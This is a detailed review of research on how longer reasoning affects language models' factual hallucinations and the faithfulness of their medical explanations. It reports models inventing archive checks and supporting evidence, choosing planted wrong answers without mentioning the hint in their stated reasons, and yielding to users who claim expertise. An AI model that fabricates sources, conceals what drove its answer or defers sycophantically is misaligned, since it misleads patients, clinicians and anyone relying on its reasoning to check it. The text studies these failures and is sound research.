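Sometimes a model declines to answer because it has used up its thinking budget. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still planning how to recall the size of a bond set at a Florida jail in 2006 when its thinking ended, and it answered "I don't know". When the model had 512 tokens, the summary of its thinking described checking news archives and court documents and finding that they all gave $2 million. The model had no access to any archive, and the correct figure was $3,000. Invented sources like these would be especially persuasive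 in a medical answer.

In Gemini 2.5 Pro, an unfinished trace had the opposite effect. One FRAMES question was who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the model reached only the new birth year and guessed Harold Macmillan. With 512, it calculated that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Of the wrong FRAMES answers that the larger budget removed, 71.5% became correct. The extra thinking helped here because the model could already recall the dates and only had to combine them.

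Training may partly explain why models guess. If reinforcement learning gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores more on average than declining. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how these models work, cites studies in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain, even on unanswerable questions. That would explain a general tendency to guess, but not why the tendency grows with thinking time in one model and shrinks in another. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause open.

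The effect of longer thinking also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Without the instruction to decline when unsure, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave wrong answers to more than 70% of SimpleQA questions and Qwen3-8B to more than 90%, whether they thought for a short or a long time. The models already answered nearly every question, so longer thinking couldn't make them answer many more.

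Multiple-choice medical exams usually have no "I don't know" option, so a model picks an answer however long it reasons. A benchmark such as MedQA therefore can't show whether longer thinking makes a model answer questions it should have declined. Such an effect could still matter when a patient asks an open question about a rare drug interaction and "I don't know" would be the best reply.

A later study, *PhantomBench* (2026), complicates the finding. It tests models with questions about terms and entities that don't exist. Reasoning models were more likely than others to decline when asked whether such a thing existed, but they invented answers more often when asked what a term meant or where a place was. More thinking did not make this worse. The hallucination rate of gpt-oss-20b, which had the largest increase in the table above, was lower at medium effort than at low.

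Part of the disagreement may come from token limits. At medium and high effort, gpt-oss-20b often wrote so much about the made-up terms that it reached the limit before it could give an answer, false or otherwise. The gap between reasoning models and other models is also weak evidence about the effect of thinking, because the models differ in training. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 58 sources for comparisons under matched conditions and found none establishing that a specific change improved a model's reasoning while making it less reliable on facts.

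### A guess that gathers support

Zhao and colleagues propose that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief, makes a model confident in a particular answer rather than just more willing to give one. Their main example is a SimpleQA question about the year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence association. The correct year is 1993.

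At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain and declined to answer. At high effort, it tried 2008 and 2004 before suggesting "maybe in 2005", and then kept returning to that year. It wrote that his CV might list the fellowship under 2005, then that it recalled seeing his name on the association's website, and finally it produced the wording of the entry, including the university and country. Between these steps it repeatedly wrote that it had to be sure, but it still answered 2005.

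The trace also contains an earlier false step that the paper doesn't discuss. Before settling on 2005, the model wrote that the association started naming fellows in 2001. That can't be true if Mylopoulos became a fellow in 1993. The mistake excluded the right answer, so all the model's later checks compared years within the wrong range.

This kind of drift is plausible because a model's trace becomes part of its input, so each mention of 2005 can make another more likely. The model also can't check a website without a search tool. When it "checks" one, it writes what the page would probably contain, and by then the trace suggests 2005.

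Zhao and colleagues measured how far into each trace the eventual wrong answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, it appeared on average 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The wrong answer also recurred more often in the longer traces.

These percentages are relative to the length of the trace, so they don't mean that the model committed itself sooner. If a low-effort trace has 300 tokens and a high-effort one has eight times as many, or 2,400, the wrong answer would first appear at about token 137 in the short trace and token 413 in the long one. The long trace also has more text after the guess, which leaves more room for repetition, so an increase in repeats would be unsurprising even without any bias.

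The analysis also covers only wrong answers. A model that recalls the right year early might repeat it just as often and support it with equally unverifiable memories. To establish confirmation bias, researchers would need to compare right and wrong guesses, or plant a guess in the trace and measure how much it shifts the answer. The Mylopoulos trace is a convincing example of invented support, but it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

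Sampling several answers to the same question gives some indirect support for confirmation bias as a cause. When the researchers drew 15 answers per question and took a majority vote, all five models they tested gave fewer wrong answers, largely because they declined to answer more often. A guess in one sample can't influence the next, since each starts from the question alone. But voting also filters out guesses that differ from one another, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of confirmation bias.

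### What a fixed model can't find out by thinking

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why extra thinking adds so little accuracy. It concerns what they call arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can infer from general patterns. In their definition, each question has *m* candidate answers, the correct answer *A* is equally likely to be any of them, and knowing the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another.

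The argument follows the information about *A* as it passes from one stage to the next.

1. During training, the model *M* may pick up some information about *A*. After that its weights stay fixed.
2. When someone asks the question, the model writes a trace *T*. The content of *T* depends on the question, the model and chance. If the true answer were different but the weights were the same, the model would have no reason to write anything different.
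3. The final answer *R* depends only on the question, the trace and chance.

Information about *A* can get lost between these stages, but none can enter after the first. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory:

I(*A*; *R*) ≤ I(*A*; *T*) ≤ I(*A*; *M*).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds for a trace of any length. It also holds for repeated "Wait" insertions and majority votes, because the same model generates all of that text.

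Another standard result, Fano's inequality, turns the limit on information into a limit on accuracy:

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I(*A*; *M*) + log 2) / log *m*.

If a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, which has 365 possible answers, the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. Random guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the true minimum is higher than the formula suggests.

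None of this proves that longer thinking increases false answers, because that also requires the model to answer more often, which the researchers observed rather than derived. In the example of 100 questions, if the model's knowledge allows at most 42 right answers, then answering 80 questions must produce at least 38 wrong ones.

The researchers tested the idea by giving GPT-5 mini 200 hard research questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, with and without a search tool. With search, when more thinking could bring in or use new evidence, it raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

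However, the argument only sets an upper limit on what a model can get right. It doesn't show that a model can reach that limit with a short reasoning trace, because the model may hold a fact in its weights and still need some thinking to recall it.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% without thinking. Across models, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall without it.

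In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps with simple facts that require no calculation. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler questions. The extra tokens apparently give the model more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA, the benefit peaked at 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined.

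The content of the trace also helped. The researchers extracted the related facts that the model had recalled, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of thinking. So a model may need to think for a while to recall relevant facts, but probably not for thousands of tokens.

The formula is also much weaker for exam questions than for birthdays. If a model has no information about a four-option question, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 50%, although guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. If the model can rule out two options, the minimum drops to zero. The theorem is therefore consistent with almost any score on a typical medical exam.

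Many medical answers aren't arbitrary. A model that doesn't recall that spironolactone can raise potassium could work it out from knowing that the drug blocks aldosterone and that aldosterone makes the kidneys excrete potassium. The answer options can also help, for example when three of them contradict a finding in the case. The chromosome that carries a particular gene is much closer to an arbitrary fact, because it can't be worked out from physiology. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real questions mix recall with reasoning, and that their limit applies only to the missing knowledge.

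### How a false step affects the rest of a trace

When a model works out an answer from other facts, a false starting fact can lead to a wrong answer even if the reasoning is sound. One FRAMES question asks for the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, so the game is *Borderlands 2*, from 2012, and the villain is Handsome Jack. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, correctly subtracted ten and chose a game from 2014. It wrote down the correct years, 2012 and 2022, at one point but dismissed them, and it answered "The Ark", an alien vessel. At low effort, it made the same dating error but declined to answer.

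A medical reasoning trace could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model invents a creatinine level of 210 µmol/L for an older woman with diabetes, then concludes that her kidneys are failing and that metformin is therefore unsafe. Because both conclusions follow from the number, a model that rechecks only its conclusions will find nothing wrong. It would have to reread the case to notice that nobody measured her creatinine.

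Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, tracked false claims through reasoning traces about internet standards. They chose this subject because official documents define what is true. When the question contained no errors, traces that ended in a false answer averaged 52.7 claims, 6.7 of them false. Traces that ended in a correct answer averaged 36.8 claims, almost none of them false. The failed traces also contained about twice as many reconsiderations (9.3 against 4.4), although they were only 37% longer. When the question did contain errors, failed traces averaged only 38.7 claims, but 7.0 were false.

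As with longer traces in general, the reconsidering may be a symptom of the errors rather than their cause. But the figures show that it is a poor safeguard. In the failed traces on error-free questions, the model corrected or rejected about 54% of its own false claims, which still left about three. If a model makes three false claims and has an independent 54% chance of catching each, at least one will go uncaught 84% of the time. These traces had all failed, so the catch rate in ordinary use is probably higher.

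The researchers then edited the traces to see whether correcting the reasoning would change the answer. The model accepted 71.8% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed the false answer. Early edits influenced the later reasoning more than late edits did. Even when the model accepted a correction, other false claims could remain in the trace or appear later. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding that reflection mostly confirms a model's existing answer and rarely changes it.

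Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the intermediate facts in their reasoning traces. Traces containing a false fact were substantially more likely to end in a false answer. Difficult questions could produce both kinds of error, but difficulty can't fully explain the link, because accuracy improved when the researchers favoured traces without false facts over other traces for the same question. Although related facts can help a model recall an answer, invented ones can therefore lead it to a false one.

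### Better at reading, worse at predicting

Thinking can reduce one kind of false statement while increasing another. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds in which a program tracks the true state and can mark every answer. Any answer that contradicts the simulated world counts as a hallucination. The simplest worlds are grids of rooms with doors, fire and rising water. Perceptual questions are about what the model can currently see, such as the number of blue balls. Causal questions are about what would happen, such as which squares will still be passable after the water rises.

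| Model | Thinking | Perceptual errors | Causal errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 3.7% | 20.1% | 5.9% |
| | medium | 1.7% | 25.2% | 6.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 2.8% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| | medium | 1.1% | 24.0% | 7.7% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can settle a perceptual question by rereading carefully, but has to imagine a series of intermediate states to make a prediction. A longer trace gives it more opportunities to invent a plausible but false state. This would be another case of a false step affecting everything after it, but they present it as a hypothesis and didn't check the traces for invented states.

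Sonnet's causal error rate rose from 19.7% without thinking to 25.0% at the lowest thinking budget, then stayed between 24.0% and 27.1% up to the maximum, so it didn't increase steadily with the budget. GPT-5.5's rate stayed close to 25% at every setting, including no thinking.

Sonnet nevertheless improved with thinking in the benchmark's other two worlds. In chess, where causal questions are about the position after a move or two, thinking cut Sonnet's overall error rate from 39.7% to 19.8% and its causal error rate from 49% to 44%. On causal questions about long records of computer commands, its accuracy rose from 89.6% without thinking to 95.3% at the maximum thinking budget. The harm to causal predictions therefore seems to depend on the grid worlds, or on how their events are described to the model, rather than on causal reasoning in general.

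## Do the reasons a model writes explain its medical answer?

The reasons a model writes often don't explain its medical answer. When researchers added a wrong answer to medical questions as a hint, three leading commercial models usually chose it, and two of them never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Experiments that alter the question or the reasoning trace also suggest the written reasons often have little influence on the answer. Most of this evidence comes from short explanations or small open models, and none of these studies isolates the effect of a longer trace.

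### Sound reasons and actual reasons

A trace is medically sound if its claims are true and support the conclusion, and faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. As the gout vignette showed, a trace can be sound without being faithful.

A trace can also be faithful and medically wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026) describe a 22-year-old man whose lips and tongue swell after a football hits his face. He has no rash and has had similar symptoms before. The physician explains that repeated swelling after minor injury suggests hereditary angioedema, in which the body lacks a protein called C1-esterase inhibitor. The best option is fresh frozen plasma, which supplies the protein. Llama-3.3-70B recognised the swelling as angioedema but chose epinephrine, the standard drug for a severe allergic reaction. If the model did reach its answer that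 way, its explanation is faithful even though it is medically wrong.

A doctor who uses the trace to check an answer needs both properties. One who knows about hereditary angioedema can find the missing step in Llama's explanation and reject the answer. But if something else in the prompt determined the answer, the doctor may find nothing wrong with the stated reasons and never learn the real one. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to grade such reasoning, also concludes that only an experiment can reveal the real reason.

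### A planted hint in an infant's case

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) planted hints in 100 MedQA questions. One is about a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair. His neutrophils, the white blood cells that kill bacteria, contain large vacuoles full of microbes. The correct answer is A, Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited disorder that affects both pigment and the killing of bacteria. Option B is leukocyte adhesion deficiency, in which neutrophils can't leave the bloodstream to reach an infection. It also causes repeated infections but doesn't explain the silver hair.

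The researchers ran each question without a hint, with a line giving the correct option, and with a line giving a wrong one, which is B in this example. Suppose a model answers A without a hint and B with the wrong one. The patient's details are the same in both prompts, so the hint probably caused the switch. If the model explains that repeated infections suggest neutrophils that can't reach the tissues, its explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the hint. If it writes that it chose B because the prompt gave B as the answer, the explanation is faithful, although the diagnosis is still wrong.

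| Model | Correct without hint | Correct with right hint | Correct with wrong hint | Chose the wrong hinted option | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 100% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 100% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 99% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude chose the wrong option about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint.

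The researchers asked the models for only two to four sentences of reasoning, so these results concern short explanations. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini may have considered the hint in a longer trace that the researchers couldn't see. A program searched the explanations for set phrases such as "the hint suggests", so it could have missed subtler mentions. A line stating that B is correct is almost an instruction, so models might follow a colleague's tentative opinion much less often.

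### Seven kinds of hint in MedOmni-45°

*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) is a benchmark that uses a wider range of hints. It has 1,804 multiple-choice questions, 500 of them from MedMCQA. The other 1,304 cover six specialties and consist of clinical cases, calculations and general medical reasoning. A language model drafted these from textbooks and Chinese licensing exams, and medical annotators checked them.

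The seven types of hint steer the model towards an option in different ways:

- citing a clinical guideline
- presenting the option as the user's suggestion
- highlighting it in the list
- referring to a questionable source
- implying it through structured metadata
- building a preference for it into the scoring instructions
- telling the model that it gave this answer before

Each type came in two versions that favoured different options. Including the prompt without a hint, there were 15 prompts per question, and seven models gave about 189,000 responses in total. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini at high effort, Llama-3.3-70B, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, and three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: QwQ, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

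Sycophancy means yielding to a user's suggestion at the expense of the facts. Ji and colleagues measure it as the share of hinted prompts on which a model chooses the suggested option after choosing a different one without the hint. They report the reverse, anti-sycophancy, so that a higher score is better. To measure faithfulness, they had another language model judge whether the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint when the answer switched, and people checked some of its judgments.

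The paper defines faithfulness in two incompatible ways. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 20 of 100 prompts and acknowledges the hint in five of those cases. The printed formula divides by all 100 prompts and gives 5%. The results chart labels the score a conditional probability, so dividing by the 20 switches would give 25%. The reported scores only make sense under the second definition. QwQ scored 84% on faithfulness, so under the printed formula it must have switched on at least 84% of prompts, yet it resisted hints better than average.

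GPT-4o resisted hints well but acknowledged only about 20% to 30% of the hints it followed. The two OpenAI models scored about 10 points higher than the open models on anti-sycophancy. o4-mini often gave no visible reasoning, so it has no faithfulness score. Average faithfulness was below 10% for hints in metadata and hints about the model's earlier answer. The earlier-answer hints rarely changed answers, so their low score is based on relatively few switches.

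Ji and colleagues combine faithfulness and anti-sycophancy into a safety score and report a "universal trade-off" between safety and accuracy. The correlation between the two scores was −0.53, but with only seven models that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy without hints, at 82.8%, and QwQ the lowest, at 78.2%. QwQ had the best balance between safety and accuracy, at 43.81°, where 45° means the two are equal. This angle doesn't measure quality, since a model that scored 20% on both would be at exactly 45°.

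Ji and colleagues also interpret one of their correlations backwards. On the MedMCQA questions, faithfulness and anti-sycophancy had a correlation of −0.72, which means that models that resisted more tended to be less likely to acknowledge the hints they did follow. Ji and colleagues conclude instead that models that yielded more were less faithful. On the other questions, the correlation was close to zero.

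### A wrong opinion from an expert physician

The Yonsei study is the only one here that combined misleading hints with test-time scaling. GPT-4o selected the most plausible wrong option for each question in MedQA, MedBullets and MedXpertQA. The researchers then attributed that option to another physician, described as a novice or an expert, who was tentative ("I think the answer is probably A") or confident ("I am confident the answer is A"). They tested the 7B versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1.

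The hints generally lowered both models' accuracy, and the effect depended on whether the physician was a novice or an expert. The researchers plot the losses but give no exact figures.

More computation restored some of the lost accuracy. A token budget 16 times larger did little for HuatuoGPT-o1 and sometimes made it worse, but combining revision with parallel sampling helped in most cases. For m1, the larger budget worked better than the combination. Both models could recover roughly the accuracy they had without a hint on MedQA, but a substantial gap remained on MedXpertQA.

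This recovery doesn't show that the traces became more faithful, because the researchers scored only the answers. It also may not show that the models became less responsive to the hint, because a larger budget raises m1's accuracy on questions without hints too. If the comparison was with its original score, m1 could have made up the loss on other questions.

Following an expert can be the right choice. A model that gets only a quarter of MedXpertQA questions right would do better by following a real specialist, but the specialist in this experiment was always wrong. A clinician needs the trace to mention the other physician's opinion, because otherwise the model's agreement looks like an independent second opinion.

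*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, also found that models yield more often to users who claim expertise. The researchers asked five open models 500 open-ended medical questions. After a correct answer, a user contradicted the model with a false claim. The models shifted towards the claim 5.1% of the time when the user was a layperson and 9.0% when the user claimed to be a physician. For a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 9.8% and 20.8%. The study's rates may be lower than those in Afolabi and colleagues' test partly because about half of its trials gave the model the verified answer in advance.

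Traces in which the model reconsidered its own answer were much more likely to end in agreement with the user. As with the link between long traces and errors, this correlation doesn't show that reconsidering caused the agreement. When the user cited invented studies after the first answer, the models wrote more about the evidence and yielded less often than when the user cited nothing.

### Changing the question or the trace

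Researchers can also alter part of the question or the trace and check whether the answer changes. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier studies outside medicine cut traces short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same after researchers remove a supposedly essential step, the model may not have needed that step.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on 14 models and four medical benchmarks in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Other edits negated a symptom or changed the patient's age or sex.

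The paper reports how often a trace mentioned the edit, how often the answer also changed, and how often neither happened. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace doesn't mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9% figure, but it is ambiguous. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A trace can also leave out a changed age because the age doesn't matter. The 16.6% figure is probably better evidence of unfaithfulness, because in those cases the answer changed but the trace didn't mention the new detail.

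In another test, the researchers deleted, reordered or altered steps in the trace and had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 points of their original score. But the models could still see the question, so they may have worked out the answer again. Xu and colleagues call the traces "decorative", meaning they don't drive the answer. Calling a trace decorative is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, because an unfaithful trace must also misdescribe what drove the answer.

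Editing a model's reasoning trace can also make the reasoning seem more influential than it is. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which studies medical models that read images, warns that a model may accept a planted false step because it defers to text in its prompt, even if its own reasoning normally has little influence on its answers.

Afolabi and colleagues had the model quote, in each reasoning step, the words in the question that supported it. They then altered the question rather than the reasoning, blacking out one quotation at a time and running the question again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that many of the stated reasons were justifications added afterwards.

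However, exam questions often repeat their clues. In the infant's case, the researchers removed "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said he had been hospitalized several times with bacterial infections. The silver hair and the vacuoles also remained. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the infections played no part.

The paper's claim that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them is also misleading. For ChatGPT-5, removing a step corrected 31% of the wrong answers on average and made 5% of the right ones wrong. But the model had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so each removal corrected two or three answers on average and made about five wrong. Overall accuracy fell in all three models.

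### Grading the steps against experts' reasoning

Comparing a model's written reasoning with an expert's tests whether the reasoning is sound, but not whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, built MedThink-Bench to test soundness. Ten medical experts wrote out the steps needed to answer each of its 500 difficult questions. A judge model checks which of these steps appear in the tested model's explanation, and the score is the percentage that appear.

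The judge's scores had correlations of 0.68 to 0.87 with those of human experts when it was given the expert steps, but only 0.01 to 0.27 when it wasn't. Without the steps, it gave all 12 models high scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, grading took about 52 minutes, compared with roughly 62 hours for the experts.

Good reasoning scores often didn't coincide with correct answers. Experts gave MedGemma-27B the highest reasoning score, 0.759, but it answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2%, but a lower reasoning score.

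One reason may be that the score rewards coverage and doesn't penalise additions. If an expert lists five steps and a model includes four of them plus an invented potassium level, the model scores 80%, as it would without the invention. A longer explanation also has more chances to include the expected steps. In one published error, the judge gave credit for a line of reasoning that the model later rejected. The method is therefore poorly suited to testing whether longer traces contain more confabulation.

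Zhou, Xie and colleagues show that a correct answer can follow from flawed reasoning, but they don't report how often. Merenda and colleagues sort questions by the type of reasoning they require, but score the answers, not the individual steps. The closest estimate of how often flawed reasoning leads to a correct answer is still from Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues, at 13% to 38% of correct answers on the Spanish residency exam.

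### Are longer traces more faithful?

None of these medical studies from 2026 isolates the effect of length on faithfulness. Xu and colleagues come closest, having tested HuatuoGPT-o1 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which write much longer traces than the other open models in their study. The edits to the question came up in the R1 model's traces about 13% of the time, compared with 10.5% across the open models. Changing the steps in its trace barely affected its accuracy. Longer traces clearly don't guarantee faithfulness, but these two models also differ from the others in training.

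The MedOmni-45° results look more favourable to reasoning models, since QwQ acknowledged hints far more often than GPT-4o. *Lie to Me* cites research outside medicine in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of length from that of training. A longer trace has more room to mention a hint, so it could score higher on acknowledgement while leaving out other influences on the answer.

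To isolate the effect of reasoning length, researchers would have to give one model the same hinted questions at several thinking budgets and check how often its traces acknowledged the hints that changed its answers. The Yonsei researchers already varied the budget with hints in place, so checking the traces from that experiment would be a good start.

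## Is missing medical knowledge the bottleneck, rather than reasoning depth?

Missing medical knowledge probably causes many of the errors that small open models make on exam questions, but it isn't the main limit on every medical task. When models work from a patient's record, reviewers mostly attribute errors to other failures, such as ignoring the patient's circumstances or confusing the order of events. Exam errors are also weaker evidence of missing knowledge than they seem, because a model that lacks a fact can give the same wrong answer as one that fails to recall or use it.

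### The argument for a knowledge bottleneck

Huang and colleagues concluded from their m1 experiments that longer reasoning stops helping because the models lack medical knowledge. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Medical questions usually require particular facts, such as which artery branches from which.
2. A model that lacks such a fact, or has learned a false version of it, can't correct this by thinking longer.
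3. Most of the errors that remain after a few thousand tokens of thinking come from missing or false facts.
4. Further gains therefore have to come from better knowledge, through more and better training data or larger models, and not from longer reasoning.

The information limit supports the claim that a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned if nothing else it knows implies that fact. It is harder to show that missing facts cause most of the remaining errors, because a model can know everything relevant about a drug and still overlook that the patient is pregnant.

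### One artery and three models

Huang and colleagues' main example is a question about the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies part of the nose and sinuses. The answer depends on the fact that this artery belongs to the internal carotid system. The 7B model trained on 1,000 examples didn't produce this fact. It reasoned for longer than the other two m1 models and still got the answer wrong. The 7B model trained on 23,000 examples and the 32B model trained on 1,000 both produced it and answered correctly after fairly short reasoning.

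The example shows that long reasoning doesn't guarantee a right answer, but it doesn't show why the small model failed. The anterior ethmoidal artery branches from the ophthalmic artery, which branches from the internal carotid. The model could have learned both facts but failed to combine them, which would be a reasoning failure that looks like a gap in knowledge.

The model may also have stored the fact without being able to recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models could recall 10–20% of the facts in their test only by thinking. Asking the small m1 model directly, in several wordings, where the artery comes from would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

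### What more data and a larger model add

The averages across Huang and colleagues' test sets seem to support the knowledge argument, because they rose with both more training examples and a larger model. But both changes can improve reasoning as well as knowledge, and the scores of the untrained models make the picture less clear:

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, step-by-step prompt | 1,000 examples | 23,000 examples |
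|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.28% | 53.41% | 57.76% | 60.32% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.65% | 60.99% | 68.24% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.12% | 61.16% | not tested | not tested |

With the 7B model, the first 1,000 examples added more to the step-by-step score than the next 22,000. If the examples helped mainly by supplying missing facts, the later 22,000 should have added much more. A thousand questions cover only a tiny part of medicine, so most of the early gain probably came from learning how to work through a question.

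The 32B result supports the same conclusion. Before training, the model did about as well as the 72B model, which is more than twice its size and probably stores more facts. After training on 1,000 examples, it scored 7 points higher than the 72B model with a step-by-step prompt. It seems unlikely that so few examples taught it more medicine than the larger model knew. They more likely helped it use what it had already learned.

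One pattern in the results favours the knowledge argument. After training on the same 1,000 examples, the 32B model scored 77.6% and the 7B model 77.5% on PubMedQA, which supplies the evidence for each question. On MedQA, where the model has to recall the facts, they scored 83.5% and 71.0%. Using 23,000 examples instead of 1,000 raised the 7B model's MedQA score by 4.8 points but lowered its PubMedQA score by 1.7 points. These results fit the idea that size and data mainly add knowledge. However, PubMedQA questions may also need less reasoning, in which case better reasoning wouldn't help much on them either.

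The evidence that better data helps, as opposed to just more data, is thin. Huang and colleagues credit the selection of difficult questions with a gain of 0.27 points at the smaller scale and 0.65 at the larger one, although the scores in their table give a larger-scale gain of 0.95. The same set of 1,000 examples produced an average of 57.76% in their main results and 56.55% in their comparison of selection methods, an unexplained difference of 1.2 points that is larger than either gain.

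### Scoring knowledge and reasoning separately

Final scores can't separate knowledge from reasoning, so *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* (2025), which comes partly from the same laboratory as m1, scores them separately within the reasoning trace. GPT-4o first divides the trace into steps. For each step that relies on a medical fact, the researchers retrieve passages from medical textbooks, and GPT-4o judges whether the step agrees with them. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that agree:

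Knowledge Index = steps that agree with the textbooks / all steps.

The other measure, Information Gain, tracks how much closer each step brings a reader to the correct answer. The "reader" is a separate language model, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B. After each step, the researchers calculate how probable this model finds the correct answer and convert the result to perplexity. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability, so a probability of 10% gives a perplexity of 10, and certainty gives 1. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step. With *t* steps, and PPL₀ as the perplexity before the first one, it is

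Information Gain = [(PPL₀ − PPL₁) + (PPL₁ − PPL₂) + … + (PPLₜ₋₁ − PPLₜ)] / *t*.

Suppose a question describes a man who drinks heavily and has become confused and unsteady, and asks which vitamin he lacks. The answer is thiamine, and its perplexity starts at 10. A model writes four steps:

| Step | Agrees with textbooks | Perplexity afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| These symptoms suggest Wernicke's encephalopathy | yes | 6 | 4 |
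| A lack of thiamine causes this disease | yes | 3 | 3 |
| Thiamine is vitamin B6 | no, it is B1 | 3 | 0 |
| Alcohol reduces the absorption of thiamine | yes | 2 | 1 |

Three of the four steps are correct, so the Knowledge Index is 75%. The falls add up to 8, so Information Gain is 8/4, or 2.

Every perplexity between the first and the last appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The formula reduces to

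Information Gain = (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) / *t*.

The score therefore depends only on the starting point, the end point and the number of steps. If the model added four true but redundant sentences about thiamine and the final perplexity stayed at 2, its Information Gain would drop from 2 to 1. A low score may mean only that the trace is long.

Neither measure is suited to detecting invented patient findings. The researchers told GPT-4o not to create a textbook query for steps that only describe the patient, so the Knowledge Index could not check the invented uric acid value in the gout vignette. That value would also make gout look more likely, which could raise the trace's Information Gain.

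### What training does to the two scores

The researchers trained a general Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL):

| Training | Knowledge Index | Information Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.71 | 0.39 |
| SFT | 63.40 | 0.22 |
| RL | 60.24 | 0.42 |

The paper concludes that SFT adds medical knowledge but damages reasoning, while RL improves both. The measured damage may come partly from the formula for Information Gain, which averages the gain over reasoning steps. If SFT left the total gain unchanged but gave the traces 77% more steps, Information Gain would fall from 0.39 to 0.22. The paper also observes that SFT adds redundant steps.

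The RL result casts doubt on the idea that the Knowledge Index measures how much a model knows. The RL data contained questions and correct answers but no worked reasoning, yet RL raised the index by more than three quarters as much as SFT did. The researchers suggest that RL steers the model away from lines of reasoning that contain false facts, rather than teaching it many new facts.

In their example, a patient has lost hearing after chemotherapy. A model trained with SFT alone attributes the loss to carboplatin and gets the drug's mechanism wrong, while the model with added RL correctly identifies cisplatin. If their explanation is right, the index also reflects how well a model selects from the facts it has stored, which depends partly on reasoning.

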